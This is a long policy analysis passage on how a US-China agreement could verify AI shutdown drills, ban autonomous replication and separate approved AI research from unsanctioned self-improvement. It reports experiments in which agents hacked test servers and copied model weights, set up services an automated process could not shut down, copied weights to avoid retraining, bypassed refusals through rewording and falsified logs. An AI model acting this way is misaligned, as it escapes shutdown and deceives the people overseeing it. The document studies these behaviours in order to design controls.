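Chinese regulators have clearer power than American ones to order a service offline, but Beijing designed that power mainly to control information. Taking a chatbot offline does not delete its weights or stop the company from training a successor. Under Chinese technical guidelines from May 2026, providers should also set up emergency intervention mechanisms, but the guidelines are not binding.

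Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, can apply to a system while it is running. None of the 40 covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to delay or withhold models but do not commit to building in a way to stop one that is already running.

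*Alex Sobel's amendment*, put to the UK Parliament, would go further by allowing regulations that let a minister direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an emergency. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a similar proposal in the House of Lords. A foreign government can more easily observe the shutdown of a data centre than the shutdown of software.

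### How could a rival witness a shutdown drill?

The two governments could agree to stop a few data centres each year while the other side watched. A drill might run as follows:

1. The host state declares the site's chips and roughly how much work they are doing. Both sides check the power meters.
2. The visiting state chooses the site and the hour, giving only a few hours' notice.
3. The official who would give the order in an emergency gives it. Observers at the official's office and at the site record the time.
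4. The site's staff cut power to the AI chips. Observers watch the meters fall to an agreed level and confirm that the service has stopped answering.
5. The chips stay off for an hour while observers at other declared sites watch for the same work restarting there.
6. The host decides when to resume.

Observers would not need to see any code or weights, but they should place their power meters close to the chips. A meter at the public grid connection would also show a drop if the site switched to batteries or generators while its chips kept running.

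A few drills can give information about many sites if the sites are chosen at random. Suppose a state has 20 declared data centres and the switch does not work at three of them. Drills at five randomly chosen sites have about a 60% chance of including at least one of the three. Ten drills raise the chance to about 89%. More drills would also cause more disruption, because customers lose service each time and any hospital that depends on the site needs a backup.

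In an ordinary shutdown drill, the AI system does not resist. But an agent that had taken over the site's management computers might block a shutdown switch that depends on them. Observers should therefore check that staff can cut the power by hand, using equipment that the site's computers cannot override. They could do this without learning anything about the model.

A working switch is also of little use if nobody presses it. Perez recalls a man who was trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. An official who must shut down a country's most valuable data centre during a crisis has far stronger reasons to hesitate. A drill that begins with the real decision-maker at least shows who that person is and that their order can reach the switch.

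### Why coverage matters more than speed

Suppose a state has 100,000 AI chips at declared facilities and stops all of them within 15 minutes, but another 2,000 chips at undeclared sites keep running the same model. If each copy needs 8 chips, 250 copies are still running.

The drill would leave 250 copies running, although it would look like a success because about 98% of the chips stopped. Stopping the declared chips in five minutes instead of 15 would not reduce that number. Bringing 1,800 of the missing chips into the agreement would reduce it to 25, even if the shutdown took an hour, because only 200 chips would remain outside the agreement.

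Shutdown speed does matter if an AI system is copying itself to another site when the order arrives. A 1,500-gigabyte file of weights takes 20 minutes to send over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, so only a shutdown within those 20 minutes would interrupt the transfer. Once a copy is running elsewhere, shutting down the original site faster won't stop it.

A foreign government should therefore care most about coverage, which a drill tests least. A drill takes place at sites the host has declared, so evidence about any others has to come from counting chips and from intelligence. Scher and Thiergart suggest making the task smaller by using strong security to keep a model's weights inside particular data centres, then monitoring those centres closely. They also note that concentrating AI computing in fewer places means fewer governments have to cooperate. Neither measure would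 help with an open-weight model.

If copies do survive, the remaining options are much worse, because the developer's government would need help from every country where a copy was running and might not know which countries those were. Perez argues that the law should also provide for failed shutdowns, with backup systems that do not depend on AI. These backups would protect a state from its rival's runaway system even if the rival never let in an observer.

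### Could an enemy use the off switch?

A shutdown route that both sides know about is a target in war, because an enemy that could trigger it might disable the other country's AI services without a physical attack. The planted requests that stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro are a small example of how this could happen. Signed shutdown orders would block crude forgeries, but spies would try to steal the secret key used to sign them.

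A state can reduce this danger by making the switch local. If only staff inside the building can cut the power, and two of them must act together, a hacker cannot do it from abroad. The shutdown takes longer because someone has to telephone the site and the staff have to confirm the order, but the delay is usually acceptable because speed matters much less than coverage. Observers would still learn where the power equipment is, so the state could hold drills at civilian sites and relay the meter readings to another room.

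Building the switch into the chips is a more troubling option. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission to run. Even hidden chips would eventually stop. But American companies design many of the leading AI chips, and Beijing would have good reason to see such a system as an American veto over its economy. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also enforce an agreement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A chip that needed both governments' permission would be less one-sided, but either government could shut down the other's data centres by refusing.

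A government may also fear that a switch built for emergencies will become a way to force it to pause AI development. Barnett and Scher, who favour such a halt, use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. An agreement on drills would be easier for Beijing or Washington to accept if it stated that each government alone decides when to shut down its own systems.

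Military systems remain the hardest case because armed forces may want some that no enemy can stop. Excluding military computers from the drills would meet this concern but reduce coverage. In the example above, exempting 5,000 of the declared chips would leave room for another 625 copies. The rival could accept this only if it believed that no commercial model would ever run on those chips, and drills at other sites would provide no evidence of that.

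## Can a ban on autonomous replication be defined and checked?

Autonomous replication occurs when an AI system sets up further running copies of itself without human approval. Both countries would be safer without it, because cutting the power to a data centre does not stop copies running elsewhere. Under the first Beijing red line, no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Nearly every term in that phrase would need a more precise definition before a treaty could use it.

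### What counts as a copy, and whose approval counts?

A file of weights does nothing until someone or something runs it, so a treaty on replication should count running copies and leave stolen files to the rules on weight security. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines or clusters without human supervision. The replica must include the weights, the agent's program and the software both need.

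A ban on an AI copying "itself" leaves a gap, because an agent could continue its task elsewhere without its own weights by downloading a published model and passing on its instructions. IDAIS counts new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as copies, but a weaker model that carries on the task would fall outside that definition. A treaty should explicitly cover such substitutes. More capable successors belong under the rules on self-improvement.

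"Human approval" also needs a limit, because a criminal who orders an agent to spread across hacked servers has given human approval. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) uses the term self-replication only for copies that a model makes without an explicit prompt, which excludes the criminal's copies. A treaty could instead count approval only from a person who had authority over both the model and the machine running it.

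Requiring human "assistance" as well as approval adds little safety, since an approved copy is just as dangerous when the person who approved it also typed the command. It would also outlaw much of ordinary cloud computing.

### What does standing approval do to the rule?

Suppose a chatbot needs 400 running copies at night and 2,000 at midday. Scheduling software starts 1,600 copies every morning and stops them every evening. If one person had to approve all of them within three hours, they would have less than seven seconds to judge each copy, which is too little time.

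Operators give standing approval, a rule set in advance that lets software start copies when demand rises. A ban on replication has to allow this, or it would forbid services that both countries run all day. But a standing approval to run as many copies as the work requires, wherever there is spare computing capacity, would permit almost any replication. The approval must therefore name the model, the permitted locations, the maximum number of copies and an end date, and the AI system must be unable to change these terms.

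Scheduling software is usually a simple program, not an AI model, but the distinction matters less once operators let AI agents manage the servers. Liu and colleagues tested 21 model variants as agents running a service on a cluster of servers. The agents had instructions to keep the service available and to take "appropriate measures" if the number of copies fell. An automated process kept shutting copies down to free resources. Eighteen of the variants started at least one extra copy in some runs. Seven sometimes also set up a separate service that this process could not reach.

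Whether these agents had approval is debatable. They had instructions to keep the service running, but none to create a separate one. The researchers counted both ordinary scaling and the separate service as replication, so a high replication rate in their results does not necessarily mean that a model escaped anything. The separate service is the more worrying result, because the cluster's owner was deliberately reducing the number of copies. A treaty could provide that the stricter limit applies when two instructions conflict like this.

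The table compares the Beijing wording, read as a rule about what systems do, with a rule based on limited standing approval.

| What happens | Beijing wording | Limited standing approval |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling software starts 1,600 copies within its limits | Unclear, because no person helps with each copy | Allowed |
| An agent starts extra copies within the limits | Unclear, for the same reason | Allowed |
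| An agent starts a copy at a site nobody approved | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An agent starts a weaker published model elsewhere to continue its task | Probably allowed | Forbidden if the rule covers substitutes |
| A criminal orders an agent to copy itself to hacked servers | Arguably allowed, because a person approved | Forbidden, because that person had no authority over the servers |

A treaty clause might read: "Each party shall ensure that no AI system operated in its jurisdiction sets up a running copy of itself, or of another model to continue its task, except within limits of place, number and time approved in writing by a person with authority over both the model and the machines."

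The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* proposes that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", a rule that a system could obey while still being able to copy itself. The Beijing signatories went further, saying that no system should "be able to" copy itself. How much this difference matters depends on what models can already do.

### The first experiments and their critics

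Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University claimed in December 2024 that AI systems had crossed the Beijing red line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they tested agents built on two open-weight models that were not the most capable of their day. The agent using Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct replicated itself in 50% of ten trials and the one using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in 90%, according to eWeek. With ten trials, a 50% result is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%. The group also reported that the agents could use replication to avoid shutdown and to create chains of copies. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves.

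Critics replied that the setting was permissive. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without AI, and some readers objected that the agents had ready-made scripts. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that the agent in the follow-up already had access to the machine that would hold the copy. The experiments showed that a model could install and start itself on a machine open to it, but not that it could obtain a machine, pay for it or remain there unnoticed.

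RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, divides autonomous replication into obtaining weights, obtaining computing power and money, setting up on new machines, and persisting there, and tests each part separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. This is a low threshold, because if the attempts are independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt is enough to give a 50% chance over ten.

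AISI reports that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were strongest at obtaining computing power and money and weaker at setting themselves up and persisting. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence undetected. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

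### What changed in 2026?

In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the steps, instructing agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server and set up a working copy of a model there. The open-weight models copied their own weights. The closed models had no access to theirs, so they copied the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B.

| Model | What it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when it did not refuse |
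|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

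In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself along a chain of test machines on three continents. It made three copies in under three hours, with no human involvement after a single initial prompt.

These results answer part of the objection to the Fudan experiments, since the agents had to gain access themselves. The task was still far easier than replicating across the real internet. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences, and the prompt told the agent where to find it. The machines also had chips suited to running the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues expect finding suitable machines to be the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

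The closed models' results also show that the word "itself" leaves a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in most of its runs, but of a less capable Qwen model rather than of Claude. Under the Beijing definition, this is not replication. Yet the Qwen copy could carry on with instructions of its own, so the server's owner would have much the same problem.

The evidence that models will copy themselves without instructions is weaker than the evidence that they can, and it depends on the setting. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. AISI, however, found no evidence yet of spontaneous attempts, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work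 accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes an escape from a sandbox, but Air and colleagues note that it involved no weight transfer or replication.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative". It counted the Fudan follow-up as weak evidence for the ability and RepliBench as weak evidence against it, so the two cancelled out. But the review covers models only up to mid-2025 and leaves out Palisade's experiment. It also treats RepliBench as a single negative result, although scores on the same tests had since risen steeply. The rating is reasonable for the 2025 evidence but probably too low for the end of 2026.

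### Is it too late to ban the ability?

The Beijing signatories wanted methods for testing the red lines before there was "a meaningful risk of them being crossed". That risk probably already exists for autonomous replication. A ban on the ability to replicate would now outlaw models that companies already sell, and open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

Developers also could not easily remove the ability to replicate. Renting a server, moving files and installing software are everyday tasks for the agents that companies sell to programmers, so a model trained to be bad at them would be a poor product. Training a model to refuse would leave the ability in place, and Air and colleagues found that rewording a request could get past the Qwen models' refusals. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing.

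Negotiators could set a threshold, such as a maximum score on an agreed test, but a low score would not prove that a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes AISI's own view that evaluations cannot currently serve as a "certification". Better evidence may never be available, because the decisive experiment would be to release a model onto the real internet. Uuk and colleagues make the more general point that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties in realistic conditions.

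Governments could still use the ability as a trigger, requiring a developer to guard a model's weights more closely and watch for unapproved copies once the model passes an agreed replication test. This would be stricter than the current policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's safety policy originally made autonomous replication a reason for stricter safeguards, but the company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI also moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released.

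### What would a register of running copies contain?

A ban on autonomous replication would be easier to check if each country kept a register of the copies its developers have authorised. The Beijing statement calls for registers of models and training runs, which would show that a model exists but not where it is running.

Registering every copy would be impractical. The chatbot in the example would generate 1,600 new entries each morning and delete them each evening, and a rival could learn from them exactly when and how much people used the service. Registering standing approvals would be better. An entry might state that a model with a given fingerprint may run in up to 2,000 copies at two named data centres until 31 March, and name the company official who approved this. Such entries would change only a few times a year.

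Inspectors could then compare the number of running copies with the limit. But at night, when the chatbot needs only 400 copies, an agent could start 1,600 more without exceeding the limit. The company would also have to record what started each copy and under which approval. The records must be stored on a separate computer, where the agents cannot alter them, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs. Inspectors could examine a random sample of the records without reading the model's weights or its users' conversations.

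If inspectors find an unregistered copy, they may never learn whether an employee or an AI system started it, and the treaty should not require them to. It could treat any unregistered copy of a listed model as a breach. Inspectors would then only have to check whether the copy had a permit. Some breaches would be clerical errors, so the first penalty should be mild, such as a duty to stop the copy and explain it.

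A register would work only for closed models, because anyone can run published weights without reporting it. The models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiment all had published weights. For such models, a treaty could rely only on whether the machine's owner had agreed to the copy.

### Could anyone notice an unregistered copy?

Measuring unexplained computing use, one of the ways to catch secret training runs, would be much less effective for detecting autonomous replication. A copy that needs ten chips uses 21,600 chip-hours in 90 days. The 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier example had 1.6 million unexplained chip-hours, enough to hide 74 such copies, or about 740 copies of a model that runs on one chip, as Qwen3.6-27B did.

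Cloud companies are better placed, because an agent that has left its developer's machines has to run somewhere. A treaty could require them to check who their customers are and report suspicious use. But passing a financial company's identity checks is one of AISI's RepliBench tasks, so identity checks may become less reliable as models improve. Air and colleagues list several signs of replication, including large file transfers, unusual chip use and agents scanning networks, but many honest customers also routinely transfer large files and set up new model servers.

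Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a million cloud accounts host an unapproved copy, and that a monitor flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Only 9 of its roughly 1,009 alarms would be real. A company could investigate that many, but sending them all to a rival government would be useless and would expose the affairs of about a thousand innocent customers. Each government should collect the reports from its own cloud companies and tell the other side only about confirmed cases.

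Speed matters more for replication than for most other incidents. Copies multiply if each one sets up more than one new copy, on average, before someone stops it. If a copy makes one attempt an hour, succeeds 5% of the time and survives for ten days, it produces 12 more. If it survives for less than 20 hours, it produces fewer than one, and the population dies out. Organisations typically took ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 security report that Air and colleagues cite. The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes an endless supply of suitable machines, so real growth would be slower. Still, a rule allowing 24 hours to notify the other government would allow more time than the 20 hours available to stop each copy in this example. A warning about replication should go out as soon as a company suspects it, before anyone has established the cause.

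### Who would want copies to spread?

Both countries want commercial systems not to replicate autonomously, whatever the other country does. A company does not want unauthorised copies of its model, because they occupy its chips and may leak the model.

Researchers in both countries also treat the danger as real. The Fudan group called for international cooperation on it, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for it along with the other main risks it tracks. Palisade has published the test environment it used, so American and Chinese officials could compare methods of testing for replication while revealing little that isn't already public. Replication would therefore be a good first subject for the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November.

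The shared interest is weaker for cyber operations. Air and colleagues think that state-aligned groups have reasons to use self-spreading AI tools, including espionage, evading sanctions and keeping access to a network while its defenders try to remove them. A ban on unapproved copying would hardly restrict such tools, but a rule requiring authority over the target machine would forbid them. The agencies that use them would probably demand an exemption from that rule.

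A state has its own reason not to build a self-replicating cyber tool on its best model. If the tool carries the model's weights, anyone who captures a working copy gets them too. A cyber command would more likely use a small published model, which has no secret weights to lose and runs on more machines. Both governments could therefore agree not to let their most capable closed models replicate outside approved sites, even for military purposes, and give up little that their agencies want.

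Such a promise would not cover self-spreading tools built on open models, which would be hard to trace. Finding a copy of Alibaba's Qwen model on an American hospital's server would not show that anyone in China had sent it, because anyone can download Qwen. If the two countries set up an incident channel, its rules should state that the model's name is not evidence of who launched it.

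## How could a treaty tell approved AI research by AI from unapproved self-improvement?

An AI system that helps to train its successor may be doing what its developer asked. The two governments could easily agree that no system should make itself or a successor more capable without the approval of the people responsible for it. They would find it much harder to agree on which of the many things AI agents now do in a laboratory count as improvement, and what a person must do to approve them.

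### How much AI research does AI perform?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or higher, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

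OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without help. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that the rate was 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

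Neither company's figure measures how much progress is due to AI. The 26% of work that Claude led may have been the easiest part. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. Tasks that look finished can also contain mistakes that take a lot of human work to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

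### Has AI made the research faster?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an evaluation group whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw unpublished results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3, which allows for doubts about the method.

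To make the estimate, METR compared how fast an index of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Anthropic builds the index by combining the models' scores on many tests. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, illustrates the comparison with an invented index whose growth doubles from 15 points a year to 30. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but calls that number very uncertain.

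The weak point is working out what caused the speed-up, because, as Thomas notes, a company's methods, data and organisation of research can all change at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. People could have produced that acceleration without much help from AI. But reasoning models appeared in 2024, so they are a weaker explanation for one company's speed-up after October 2025.

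The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers, so the public must rely on METR's judgement. METR has been willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's case about AI research in its February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the size, wording and framing of a staff survey.

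OpenAI's results show no comparable doubling. According to the Russian report, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch's capability index. Epoch estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap, but the difference is only about 17%.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, they could be consistent with a doubling of overall speed. If AI does 52% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.48 + 0.52/12, or about 52% of the original, a speed-up of 1.9. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the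 others. At Anthropic the slow part is now people reviewing code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world*.

### Four wordings and five activities

A treaty could draw the line in at least four ways:

- A named person must approve each training run.
- No training run may use more than a fixed amount of computing power.
- AI may not speed up a developer's research beyond a fixed multiple of its earlier pace.
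- No AI system may alter its own weights while it is in operation.

Here is how each would treat five things that agents already do, at least in part.

| Activity | Named person approves each run | Cap on computing per run | Limit on speed-up | Ban on altering own weights in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the settings of a training run | Allowed, but each trial may need a signature | Allowed, however many small trials it takes | Counts towards the limit | Allowed |
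| Writing faster code for AI chips | Not covered | Not covered | Counts towards the limit | Allowed |
| Generating training data | Not covered until a run uses the data | Not covered unless the cap includes this work | Counts towards the limit | Allowed |
| Launching runs under standing approval | Forbidden, unless standing approval is enough | Allowed below the cap | Counts towards the limit | Allowed |
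| Designing its successor | Allowed once a person signs | Allowed below the cap | Counts towards the limit | Allowed, because the successor has new weights |

#### Approval of each run

If a named person had to approve every training run, an agent that tested 300 combinations of settings overnight on small models would need 300 signatures for mostly routine work. The rule would also miss an agent writing chip code, which involves no training run, even though faster code lets the company run more agents and experiments on the same chips.

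The rule does have one strength, which is that an inspector can check whether someone signed for the training run without establishing who had an idea. OpenAI's researchers attributed the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). An inspector could not decide from these accounts whether an AI system had designed its successor.

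#### A cap on computing power

Faster chip code weakens a cap on chip-hours but not a cap on the number of calculations. If code runs twice as fast, a developer can do twice as much within the same number of chip-hours.

A cap on training computation would have a bigger gap if it left out the computation used to generate training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, while generating a token takes about two. Suppose an agent uses a model the same size as the one being trained to write ten drafts of every training example, and keeps the best. Generating the data then takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept. A cap that counted only the six for training would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

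Scher and Thiergart's example rule limits the first and largest stage of training, but they accept that future agreements may need to address later stages and the running of finished models. A developer could also get around a per-run cap by dividing the work. Ten runs at 90% of the cap, each starting from the last one's results, would use nine times the computing allowed for one run without breaking the rule.

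#### A limit on speed-up

The speed-up limit is the only wording that covers all five activities, and it comes closest to what the governments fear, but it is also the hardest to apply. If a treaty allowed no more than twice the earlier pace, METR's central estimate would put Anthropic just inside the limit, while its confidence interval runs from well below the limit to well above it. METR reached that result with eleven weeks of access, which neither government is likely to give the other.

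A treaty limit on the speed of AI progress would have to cover either all progress or only the part due to AI. If it covered all progress, a company could break it because its human researchers did unusually well. If it covered only AI's part, someone would have to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

Slowing AI-driven research might also slow work on safety. Anthropic reported that safety received about 6% of the computing it used for AI research in a sample week in July, but about 12% of the computing used for research that AI itself carried out. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* says the company considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. An agreement would therefore need an exemption for safety research, and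 the two sides would have to agree on what it covers.

#### A ban on altering weights in operation

The ban on altering weights would not stop any of the five activities, although it matches the popular picture of a machine rewriting itself. Agents improve models by ordinary training, which produces a new file of weights and leaves the old one unchanged. An agent can also become more capable by keeping better notes or rewriting the program that calls the model. Yet the ban would cover a spam filter that updates itself as messages arrive.

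A rule against models changing while they run could still be a useful supporting rule for listed frontier models. A model that changes while it runs may no longer have the properties it had when testers examined it, and it would not match the fingerprint in a register of authorised copies.

### When does approval become a formality?

Human approval adds little if the person approving the work cannot follow it. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000. A second system, which reviews activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person, as Mint reports. These reviewers look for misbehaviour and do not approve training runs, but people approving runs would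 face the same shortage of human attention.

At OpenAI in October, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or almost 46 hours of work, per researcher each day. A researcher who spent eight hours only checking that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it.

Approvers cannot read everything, so a treaty should specify what they must decide. They could approve a written plan that gives the purpose of the work, the most computing power it may use, its end date and the results that would make the company stop. This would extend limited standing approval from running copies to research. The agent could tune settings and launch small runs within the plan, but only a person could expand the plan. A clause might read: "Each party shall ensure that no AI system in its jurisdiction starts a training run, or a series of runs leading to the same model, that exceeds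 an agreed amount of computing power, until a named person has approved such a plan in writing."

The clause closes the loophole of using ten successive runs, though the parties would need to define when two runs lead to the same model. It leaves chip code and training data unregulated until a large run uses them. This gap is tolerable for data, which does nothing by itself, but more serious for chip code.

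A company could test whether its approvers understand the plans they sign by slipping flawed plans in among the real ones. Their signatures would be decent evidence of understanding if they stopped 18 of 20 flawed plans, but close to worthless if they stopped only four. The two governments could exchange these results without revealing what the real plans contained. A company could cheat by planting obvious flaws, so the governments would have to agree on the kinds of flaw to use.

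### How existing proposals draw the line

The documents that already address self-improvement mostly do not ask whether anyone approved it.

| Document | Where the line falls | Does human approval change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines (2024) | Improvement "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | How capable AI is at research and how far it speeds it up | No |
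| Draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) | The size of training runs, and certain dangerous research | No |
| AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" (2026) | A level of capability, with training only in audited places | No |

Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if it improves every researcher's work over its 2024 level as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces new generations of model in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. In a poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. That comparison closely resembles the "High" threshold,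 but the poll measured the preferences of 28 employees rather than their output.

Companies use these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. A model could cross both with its developer's full approval, so they do not define unsanctioned self-improvement. A threshold set at full automation would also take effect late, because research might speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. METR criticized Anthropic's February report partly for overlooking this possibility.

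The institute's draft would have states limit the scale of training and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. The ban is useful because, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a limit on computing would not by itself pause AI development, since better data and algorithms would continue to improve models. But a ban on a kind of research would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, because inspectors would have to judge what an experiment was for.

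Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. As Gan summarises it, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research becomes transparent. AI could do most of the research before the pause without breaking the agreement. But the plan requires both sides to recognise when their models reach the level of a top human expert, and to accept far more openness about research than either now allows.

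### How growing computing power erodes a limit

A fixed cap on computation becomes easier to break in secret as a country's computing power grows, because a forbidden run takes up a smaller share of its chips. Suppose such a run would occupy all of a country's AI chips for 90 days when the treaty is signed. If the country's computing power doubles every six months, then two years later the same run would occupy all of its chips for less than six days, or one-sixteenth of them for 90 days.

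Better algorithms already weaken a cap on computing, and AI-driven research speeds this up. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the computing needed for a given ability would halve every six months instead of every year. After three years, a run could match the original with one sixty-fourth of the computing, rather than one-eighth. A cap that ignores automated research may therefore fail sooner the more that research succeeds.

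Gan analyses the same problem for a complete pause. In his example, the trailing country is six months behind. It needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because 81% of its progress at the start comes from learning what the leader already knows, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme catches up in 8.6 months if it begins after one year and in 5.7 months if it begins after two.

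The model then calculates how much time the monitors need. Each country receives 2.5 points if both comply, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond in time. If the chance of escaping detection is q, breaking out is worth 3.2q + 1(1 − q), which exceeds 2.5 once q is above 68%. Monitors therefore need at least a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time. Cooperation is worth 1.5 points more than racing, so neither country will give up more than that for monitoring. In the example, giving up 1.5 points provides monitoring that would discover a breakout after 18 months on average and needs about 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on adequate monitoring would require giving up more than the pause is worth.

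Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and the end date moves a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
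| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never holds |

Even deterrence that works in theory would leave a breakout with a 68% chance of success, and a government might reasonably demand better odds. The example also treats a rival's passing the frozen frontier as a decisive loss. In the model's projection, though, a trailing country that did so would still reach the final level of capability after the leader, provided the leader restarted on schedule. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the deadline is less severe than the example suggests.

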